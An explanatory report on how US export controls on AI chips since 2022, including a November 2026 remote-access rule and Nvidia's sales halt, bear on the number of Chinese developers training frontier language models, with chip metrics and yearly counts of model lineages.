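# US chip export controls and the number of Chinese frontier AI developers

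## What the question is and what counts as a separate frontier developer

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machinery and memory used to make them. Chinese companies have nonetheless continued to train large general-purpose AI models, some of them close in ability to the best American ones. The effect of the restrictions on the number of such companies is a narrower question than whether they have slowed Chinese AI as a whole. The two questions can have different answers, because a country could keep up through one very well supplied developer or through ten with limited supplies.

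Lynskey, in *LLM History Series*, divides the Chinese field into independent start-ups and large technology companies with revenue from other business. Nine names come up again and again:

- DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, became famous worldwide in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.
- Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, makes the Kimi models.
- Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM models and does much of its business by installing them on customers' own machines.
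- MiniMax, a start-up in Shanghai, earned 73.1% of its revenue outside China as of September 2025, according to China Innovation Watch.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, trains the Qwen models and designs some of its own chips.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, trains the Doubao models.
- Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, trains the Hunyuan models.
- Baidu, the search company, trains the ERNIE models and has a chip business, Kunlunxin.
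- Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, designs the Ascend chips, China's main alternative to those of the American company Nvidia, and also trains models.

### What the chips do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialized for the arithmetic that language models use. Running a model means multiplying and adding with its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, and an accelerator does many thousands of those multiplications at once. Training also compares the model's prediction of the next token, or fragment of text, with the actual one, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Training repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

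DeepSeek's engineers reported that the full training of their V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a figure that *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes. A single H800 would have needed about 318 years to do this, while 2,000 running nonstop would need 58 days.

The chips also have to work as one machine. Each handles part of the model or the text, and all must exchange results before the next round of adjustments can begin, so a slow connection leaves them idle. According to InfoQ (2025), Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on servers of eight H800s each, with fast direct links inside every server and eight network connections of 400 gigabits per second to the others. A thousand chips scattered among a hundred owners would be of little use for training such a model.

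Developers need chips for more than the training run that produces a finished model. Before that run, researchers test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of research and development spending on computing power at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. A company that can get only enough chips for one big run will therefore struggle to develop its next model.

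A developer also needs chips to serve its users. Moonshot's largest model of mid-2026, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than seventeen Nvidia H100 chips can hold at 80 gigabytes each. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more linked accelerators to run the model well. When demand outgrows its chips, a developer must choose between turning away paying customers and taking chips from its researchers. In April 2026 Caixin Global (2026) reported outages, rationing and price rises at MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, as AI agents multiplied the number of tokens that customers used. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3's launch in July because it was short of compute, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

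### Measuring compute in H100-equivalents

Chips differ too much for a plain count to be meaningful. The usual unit is instead the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which the research group Epoch AI uses in its database of chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divided by the same figure for Nvidia's H100 and multiplied by the number of chips.

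For example, Nvidia rates the H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market, at 296 trillion such operations per second and the H100 at about 1,979 trillion, so one H20 is 296 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, which is equivalent to 223,658 H100e. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving together.

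The H20 also shows how H100e can mislead. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk's analyst judges it arguably better than the H100 at serving users, though it counts as less than a sixth of an H100 in H100e. The gap between H100e and serving capacity may be growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 put the past year's growth in capacity to serve AI agents at 4.6-fold, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. Agents hold long conversations, which fill a chip's memory and, as SemiAnalysis explains, force servers to exchange large amounts of stored data.

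The H100e figure leaves out networking. An H800 counts as exactly one H100e, although Nvidia had slowed its links to other chips to satisfy the American rules of the time. The figure also leaves out software, which makes Chinese chips hard to rate. Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for its Ascend 910C, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes one at about twice the 16-bit figure. ChinaTalk's analyst regards it as an open question whether engineers can get that performance out of the chip in practice. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says participants at the Shanghai AI conference described the engineering time spent adapting models to Chinese hardware as one of the burdens of scarce chips. An H100e total is therefore a fair first guide to how much training a stock of chips could support, but a poor guide to how many users it could serve or how much labour it would require.

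### Lineages and the frontier

Lineages are a better unit for counting developers than models, since one company may release a dozen models in a year. A lineage is a succession of models that one developer pretrains itself, with its own staff, data and compute. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. China's official model registry groups releases in a similar way. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* notes that the many DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi releases of 2025 appear in it as three entries.

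A company that builds its model from another developer's weights does not have its own lineage, however good its product. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, has said it built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, so Composer 2 counts as part of Moonshot's lineage. Such a company can later start its own lineage. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese labs first built on Llama, whose weights the American company Meta had released, before training their own models.

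From here on, a frontier developer means an organisation with its own lineage whose best model is no more than about twelve months behind the best public model. Both the lineage requirement and the twelve-month limit are open to dispute.

Requiring pretraining seems right for a question about export controls, even if it would be wrong for a study of AI products, because pretraining is the stage that most needs a large cluster of linked chips and so is where the controls should have the most effect. The objection is that much of what makes a recent model useful comes after pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) and then merging them into one. A firm with enough talent could do the same with downloaded weights and produce a better model than the original.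 A regulator might well care about such a firm, but the firm would have skipped pretraining and would depend on another company continuing to publish its weights.

The twelve-month limit is more arbitrary, because the lag depends on the test. DeepSeek's engineers put V4 roughly three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, about four months behind closed ones on a general capability index. Epoch's October 2026 estimate for cybersecurity was six to seven months. Results from live, timed strategy games suggest a longer lag. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 performed somewhat worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model 10 to 13 months older. On that evidence alone, Moonshot would be a borderline case. A three-month limit would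 exclude even the best open-weight developers on Epoch's average, while a two-year limit could keep a company on the list long after it had stopped training models.

Drawing the line by training compute instead would assume an answer to part of the question. A common rule of thumb for training compute multiplies six operations by the number of weights active per token and by the number of tokens. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32.6 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens, which makes about 3×10²⁴ operations of pretraining. The largest run known to Epoch AI took about 5×10²⁶, some 160 times as many. It was for xAI's Grok 4, released in the same month as Kimi K2. A compute threshold would have excluded Kimi K2, even though it ranked fifth overall that July on LMSYS Arena, a site where users vote between models.

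### How separate two developers are

Two companies are not necessarily two independent efforts. Moonshot openly gave Kimi K2 the same general design as DeepSeek-V3. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or experts. They each have 61 layers, send each token to eight experts, and use a method DeepSeek developed for compressing the model's working memory. Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads, the components that relate each word to the others. DeepSeek has since borrowed from Moonshot too, training DeepSeek-V4 with Muon, a training algorithm Moonshot had already used for Kimi K2.

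Shared design is a fairly weak tie. Moonshot still chose its own data, ran its own training and could have made its own mistakes. By 2026 the two companies also had different priorities: DeepSeek concentrated on processing long documents with less computation, and Moonshot on a much larger pretrained model. Adapted weights are a far stronger tie, since the second model starts with everything the first one learned, including its faults. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, falls somewhere between, as it can carry over habits and errors without any copying of weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot both distil from specialist models they trained themselves, which does not make their models any less independent. Independence is in doubt when the teacher model belongs to a competitor, and outsiders can rarely see how much of a model's training came from that source.

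The number of lineages matters for two practical reasons. With more lineages, a government has to regulate more separate organisations, or a foreign negotiator has to persuade more of them, before a safety measure covers the field. Asia Society found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, so it matters which developers the rules cover. More lineages also make it less likely that every model has the same flaw. Suppose that four developers each have a 20% chance of producing a model with a certain flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all four models have it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If all four distil from one teacher and the flaw always passes on, the chance is 20%. A shared flaw could also affect users outside China. Fortune reports that at one point in mid-July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, all came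 from Chinese companies.

### Narrowing and widening

There are two rival accounts of how the controls have affected the number of Chinese frontier developers. The narrowing hypothesis is that scarce chips leave room for only a few well-supplied developers, and the rest give up pretraining. Some have certainly given up. Chinese media and investors speak of six "AI tigers", which Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* lists as Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and 01.AI. Caixin Global (2025) reports that by December 2025 several of them had stopped competing to build foundation models, while Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot continued. But Caixin stresses rising costs, and costs would have risen even without export controls. The effect of the controls is the difference between the number of developers China has and the number it would have had with free access to chips,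 and the second number can't be observed.

The widening hypothesis concerns the longer run. By cutting Chinese companies off from Nvidia, the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have had to compete for, and a large domestic chip supply could eventually support more developers than imports would have. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* calls the controls a "catalyst" for China's chip industry. But a larger chip industry would not automatically support more developers, because a lineage requires pretraining. From a study of 1,604 job postings, Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to serve models but rarely to pretrain large ones. Still, serving models on Huawei chips can free Nvidia chips for training, so domestic supply could help sustain a developer well before anyone pretrains a frontier model on domestic chips.

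Both hypotheses can be true at different times. Chip scarcity could reduce the number of developers for some years, and domestic chips could increase it again later. In that case, a count from 2026 would support the first hypothesis but would not be evidence against the second.

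## What the export controls have restricted since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. Its AI rules have targeted finished chips, the means of making chips, and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A limit on finished chips takes effect within months, and how it changes the number of developers depends on who gets the chips that are still legal. A limit on chipmaking tools or memory lets today's developers keep the chips they have, but reduces what Chinese factories can make for them in later years. A start-up without the money or the licence to buy a thousand chips can rent them for three months instead. BIS placed almost no restrictions on renting until November 2026.

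Most of the rules require exporters to get a licence rather than banning exports outright, and BIS decides separately how strictly to review applications. It refuses almost all of them under a "presumption of denial", but applicants have a real chance of approval under "case-by-case" review. The biggest loosening so far, in January 2026, changed only the review policy, not the technical limits.

### October 2022: the A100 and H100

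BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for China if it reached limits on both arithmetic performance and the speed of its links to other chips. The performance limit was a score of 4,800 on a measure that BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP). Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the link limit as 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, and lists the review policy for China as a presumption of denial.

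TPP is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It can also do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP (624 × 8 = 4,992). Multiplying by length puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slower, high-precision arithmetic on the same scale. The A100 exceeded the TPP limit by 4%, and its link speed of 600 gigabytes per second exactly matched the link-speed limit, which suggests that BIS set the limits to cover that chip. The newer H100 far exceeded both limits, with a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 and links of 900 gigabytes per second.

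The controls covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could keep a chip's full processing performance and slow its links. It did this with the A800 and H800, which match the A100 and H100 in TPP but have links of only 400 gigabytes per second. The slower links mainly affected large training runs, and engineers could reduce the loss by arranging the work so that chips communicated less. For about a year, any Chinese company with enough money could legally buy the H100's processing performance without a licence, and sales were not limited to approved customers.

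The October 2022 rule also restricted the supply of American equipment and expertise to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which for processors meant roughly the 14- to 16-nanometre generation or newer. BIS's chip export limits also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including those shipped directly from Taiwan to China.

### October 2023: performance density and the H20

A year later BIS closed the loophole that had allowed sales of the A800 and H800 to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The new version of the controls dropped link speed as a criterion, so a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence regardless. This made the A800 and H800 as hard to sell in China as the chips they had replaced. BIS restated that the controls were meant to hold back China's military modernization and surveillance.

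BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have split one powerful processor into several smaller ones, each with a TPP under 4,800, for the customer to join up again. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now fell into the strictest category if its density was 5.92 or more. According to Export Compliance Daily, a milder category covered chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

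Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the licensing thresholds. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. Chips with a TPP above 1,600 also needed a licence if their performance density reached 3.2. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with much of its arithmetic hardware switched off, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. It therefore needed no licence. BIS had set no limit on link speed or memory, so Nvidia kept the H100's full link speed and fitted faster memory.

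The figures below are for the versions of each chip that Nvidia makes for large servers. Speeds are in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed | Memory speed | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Until autumn 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Not since autumn 2022 |
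| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Early 2023 to October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Early 2024 to April 2025; by licence from summer 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | By licence from January 2026 |

For training, the step down from the H800 to the H20 was much larger than the step from the H100 to the H800. A developer needs almost seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H800, plus the servers, electricity and network connections to run them. The H20 was better suited to serving users than to training because it has fast memory.

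### December 2024 and January 2025: memory, tools and foundries

The Biden administration's last large rules dealt mostly with chipmaking. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect on 2 December 2024, added more types of chipmaking equipment to BIS's control list and restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI accelerator. The limit for HBM was 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory package, which covered every kind then in production.

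The memory control did not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, so AI developers could still legally buy Nvidia's H20. But Chinese chip designers such as Huawei could no longer import the same memory for their own processors. In the short run, this would tend to keep developers dependent on Nvidia.

Chinese designers could also get advanced chips by having a foreign foundry make them. A foundry is a factory that produces chips to other companies' designs, and the largest is TSMC in Taiwan. In 2024 analysts found silicon made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's Ascend processors. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Under this rule, a foundry must presume that any advanced processor it makes for a customer is a data-centre AI chip in the strictest category, and get a licence before shipping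 it, unless it can show otherwise. It can do so if BIS has approved the chip's designer, if the designer meets BIS's criteria for authorisation, or if an approved packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful accelerator (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

In the same week BIS published a much broader rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, and to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), exports to 18 allied countries would have qualified for an exception. Companies based in the United States or those countries could have applied for a general authorisation to build data centres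 abroad. Companies from most other places could have applied for authorisations limited to one country.

The diffusion rule would have affected Chinese developers mainly through third countries, because China was already under tighter controls. By limiting the chips a country like Malaysia could import, the rule would also have limited the computing power its data centres could rent to Chinese customers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

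### From the H20 ban to the H200 licences

By then the administration had tightened the controls on China in another way. On 9 April 2025 it informed Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence. The letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two, but it contained no number comparable to the 4,800 limit. BIS had left these features unregulated in October 2023. Unlike the two earlier changes, this one left Nvidia with no similarly powerful substitute that it could sell in China without a licence.

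The H20 ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences for the chip, and in August President Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales in return. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the limit of 4,800, which remained in force. BIS carried out the decision in a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Under the rule, BIS reviews applications case by case, rather than with a presumption of denial, for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes per second.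 BIS named the H200 and the MI325X, from Nvidia's rival AMD, as examples. The MI325X falls narrowly within these thresholds, at about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 is well over both, at about 36,000 TPP and 8,000 gigabytes per second.

To qualify, the exporter must certify that the order will not delay chips for American customers or take foundry capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must enter the United States before they go to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the government charges a 25% tariff when they enter. The presumption of denial still applies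 to chips sent to China from any other country.

Any Chinese company that was not under separate sanctions could order the H800 or, before April 2025, the H20, but for the H200 Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne. A developer outside the ten might be able to rent from one of them, but the application must list remote users who are in China or have a Chinese parent company. American officials can therefore take a start-up into account even if it only rents the chips. If approvals went mostly to platform companies, the rule could increase China's total supply of compute while leaving independent developers further behind.

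### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company can use chips without bringing them into China, either by setting up a subsidiary in another country and buying them there or by renting them in someone else's data centre. For years BIS treated these two routes very differently.

Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is located. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule later moved this requirement into its worldwide licensing system. When the administration abandoned the diffusion rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS replied a year later, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that it did. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators could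 keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

China's commerce ministry protested, but Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that trade lawyers saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction. They were right about the text, but the guidance may have had a larger effect in practice if some sellers had spent the previous year following a looser reading of the rules.

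Renting stayed legal because BIS did not regard it as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed this view in 2014. As a result, a Malaysian company could buy H100s, or newer chips that no Chinese company could legally buy anywhere, and rent them to a developer in Beijing.

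### The rule of November 2026

The position changed with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule applies at once, but the agency may revise it after public comment, which in this case runs until 19 January 2027. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Its timing was partly due to the scrutiny of Megaspeed, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

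Under the central provision, an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP in total, which is roughly 760 H100s (at 15,832 TPP each) or 330 B200s.

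The threshold is low for frontier AI. Even so, DeepSeek-V3's training run would have taken only about five months on 758 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A developer could therefore still rent enough chips to train a model like those of late 2024 without the data centre needing a licence. But it would have no chips left over for experiments, and would fall further behind with each larger generation of models.

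An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, a developer that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites would apparently stay below the threshold at every site. Those chips could serve users or run small experiments but could not be combined for one large training run, so the rule restricts pretraining most.

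It is less clear whether BIS will apply the limit to each customer or to all Chinese customers combined, which could matter a good deal for smaller developers. The rule's summary refers to data centres that supply "companies" with Chinese headquarters, while the background section refers to compute for "an entity". If each customer has its own allowance, a data centre could serve ten start-ups with 500 H100s each. If BIS combines all Chinese customers, a second such start-up would put the data centre over the limit, and the operator might prefer one customer large enough to justify a licence application. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how compute is totalled as key issues for the public comments.

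Other parts of the provision deal with chips already abroad. If an operator buys chips for local customers and later rents a significant volume to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already providing such services before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which could affect their next order of chips. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also made contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements had been legal.

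BIS will review the licence applications case by case, so some large rentals may continue. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, which social networks and online shops use to choose what to show each user. This exemption helps companies like ByteDance and Alibaba a lot, but is probably of no use to DeepSeek or Moonshot. It could be hard to police, since chips used to rank videos can often train language models too.

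The second main provision adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a licence, because BIS sees a higher risk there that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep supplying its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one even if it has no Chinese customers. BIS also threatened penalties, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

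BIS also gave foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the January 2025 presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based. This makes it harder for Chinese designers to get advanced processors made in Taiwan or South Korea, and leaves them more dependent on factories in China.

The rule formally ended most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and continued to apply its controls worldwide to chips made abroad with American technology.

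A Chinese developer that wants to import H200s into China or rent a large number of them in Malaysia faces case-by-case review but, somewhat oddly, one that wants to buy an H200 for its own data centre in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial under the January rule. Congress may change the rules again. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and ABC News lists Senate proposals that would let Congress review chip licences, have the Commerce Department track exported chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking tools.

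### Nvidia's halt of sales

Licensed sales of the H200 stopped in the same month, although no new rule prohibited them. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter ending 25 October and included none in its forecast for the next quarter. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing had been restricting imports of the chip, so American policy may not have been the main cause.

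Nvidia then went further than the November rule required. *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The server makers Dell and Supermicro told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would block their orders. The rule requires only a licence there and exempts American companies. While the halt lasts, data centres cannot add Nvidia servers from these suppliers to rent out, even if they could get a licence. Morrison Foerster's list of BIS's November changes does not include the licensing policy for the H200, so Nvidia could apparently resume H200 sales to China without a new rule if Beijing let the chips in.

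## How many Chinese developers have trained frontier models since 2022

No Chinese developer was within twelve months of the best public model at the end of 2022. In early December 2026 at least four were: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The real number is probably closer to eight, because several other Chinese companies train large models that outsiders have tested little or not at all.

A developer's lag on a given day is the time since any public model first matched that developer's best score. The lag grows by a day every day until the developer releases a better model. A developer whose models come out six months behind therefore needs a better one about every six months to stay within a twelve-month limit.

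The table below includes companies but not universities or public institutes. It includes each company from the year of its first widely noticed language model until the company stops pretraining large general-purpose models.

| End of | Within twelve months, judging by test scores | Other companies with large models of their own | Entered | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu | (starting point) | (starting point) |
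| 2023 | 01.AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Baichuan, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, iFlytek, MiniMax, Moonshot, SenseTime, Skywork, Tencent, Zhipu | 01.AI, Baichuan, ByteDance, DeepSeek, iFlytek, MiniMax, Moonshot, SenseTime, Skywork | None known |
| 2024 | 01.AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Baichuan, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, iFlytek, MiniMax, Moonshot, SenseTime, Skywork, StepFun, Tencent, Zhipu | StepFun | None known |
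| 2025 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu | Ant, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, iFlytek, Meituan, MiniMax, SenseTime, StepFun, Tencent, Xiaomi | Ant, Meituan, Xiaomi | 01.AI, Baichuan, Skywork |
| Early December 2026 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu | Ant, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, iFlytek, Meituan, MiniMax, SenseTime, StepFun, Tencent, Xiaomi | None known | None known |

The second column is a minimum, since some companies in the third were probably within twelve months too. The two columns together total 14 companies at the end of 2023 and 15 at each later date. In 2025, three companies left this group and three others joined it.

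The evidence for the early years is thin. The strongest Chinese model of 2022 was probably GLM-130B, from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, which performed at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. For 2023 the best available comparison is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Alibaba's largest Qwen model scored about 77%, 01.AI's Yi-34B about 76% and DeepSeek's first large model about 71%, compared with 70% for the model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first public model to beat all three, so they were eight or nine months behind when they came out that November. The developers ran these tests themselves, and a model may have seen the questions in training, so the real lags could be longer.

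By the end of 2024, the evidence that DeepSeek had trained a frontier model was firmer. On a composite of four tests, SemiAnalysis scored DeepSeek-V3, released that December, at 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May, at 95.5. Alibaba reported that its Qwen2.5 was competitive with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as GPT-4o. 01.AI's Yi-Lightning ranked above the May version of GPT-4o in user votes.

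The comparison for 2025 can use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek-V3.2 at 146.5, Alibaba's best open Qwen3 model at 145.8, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at 145.6 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 at 144.6. All four scored higher than OpenAI's o3-mini (141.6) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released in January and February 2025.

### What other observers have counted

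Outside counts range from two developers to more than a hundred models, mostly because observers have used very different criteria. Chinese media called the rush of new models in 2023 the "war of a hundred models". In May of that year, a study by institutes linked to China's science ministry counted 79 Chinese models with at least a billion weights. That threshold is very low. By the usual rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per weight, a model with a billion weights takes about 1.2×10²⁰ operations to train, which a single H800 could do in three or four days. Training DeepSeek-V3 on the same chip would have taken three centuries.

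The label "AI tigers" referred to six start-ups that had attracted attention and money. It was not based on ability, and it left out DeepSeek. Four of the six (Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun) were apparently still training their own models in late 2026.

Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, published a more useful list in August 2025. It ranked 19 Chinese developers by the quality and quantity of their open releases, and said that this was not a ranking of raw ability. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team made up the "frontier" tier, and Moonshot and Zhipu were "close competitors". The other 15 were in three lower tiers, from "noteworthy" to "honorable mentions".

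Several of the 19 built at least partly on other teams' models. Skywork had pretrained its own models but had switched to adapting DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. A second Alibaba unit built mostly on Qwen, and a vision lab close to the Shanghai AI Laboratory had also moved towards Qwen for the language part of its models. Others on the list concentrated on small models or on research.

Four months later, *2025 Open Models Year in Review* (Brand and Lambert, 2025) revised the tiers and added Western developers. Moonshot joined DeepSeek and Qwen at the top. MiniMax rose to join Zhipu as a close competitor after releasing M2, which Brand and Lambert considered a remarkable improvement on its mediocre M1 model. Ant's Ling team moved from the bottom tier to "noteworthy", alongside Tencent, StepFun and a newcomer, Meituan.

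Lambert and Brand reviewed the field again in July 2026 in a podcast, *Open models recap*, and counted "seven to eight Chinese labs": Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Xiaomi, Ant and Meituan. They now put Moonshot and Zhipu at the frontier, with DeepSeek and Alibaba a step below. They disagreed about MiniMax, which Brand thought was still trying to build the most capable models and Lambert doubted was. Their top five companies were still the same as in December, but in a different order.

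The ranking of Chinese developers has kept changing. *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, against 44 each for MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and 43 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. By October Moonshot led Zhipu by 14 points on a newer version of the index. Such reversals would be surprising if scarce chips had already decided the contest in favour of one or two companies, but they are compatible with a contest among four or five.

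All these rankings undercount developers that keep their weights closed. The clearest case is ByteDance, which Interconnects placed in its second-lowest tier in August 2025, beside much smaller efforts, and still ranked low in December. Brand and Lambert called it a strong research organisation whose open releases did not yet reflect its ability. Alibaba may also become harder to count, since it has not released the weights of its newest flagship model.

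The bias also exaggerates how many developers appeared in 2025. StepFun and MiniMax had trained closed models before they began publishing weights that year, and Moonshot's first models were also closed. A count based only on open releases would wrongly treat all three as new.

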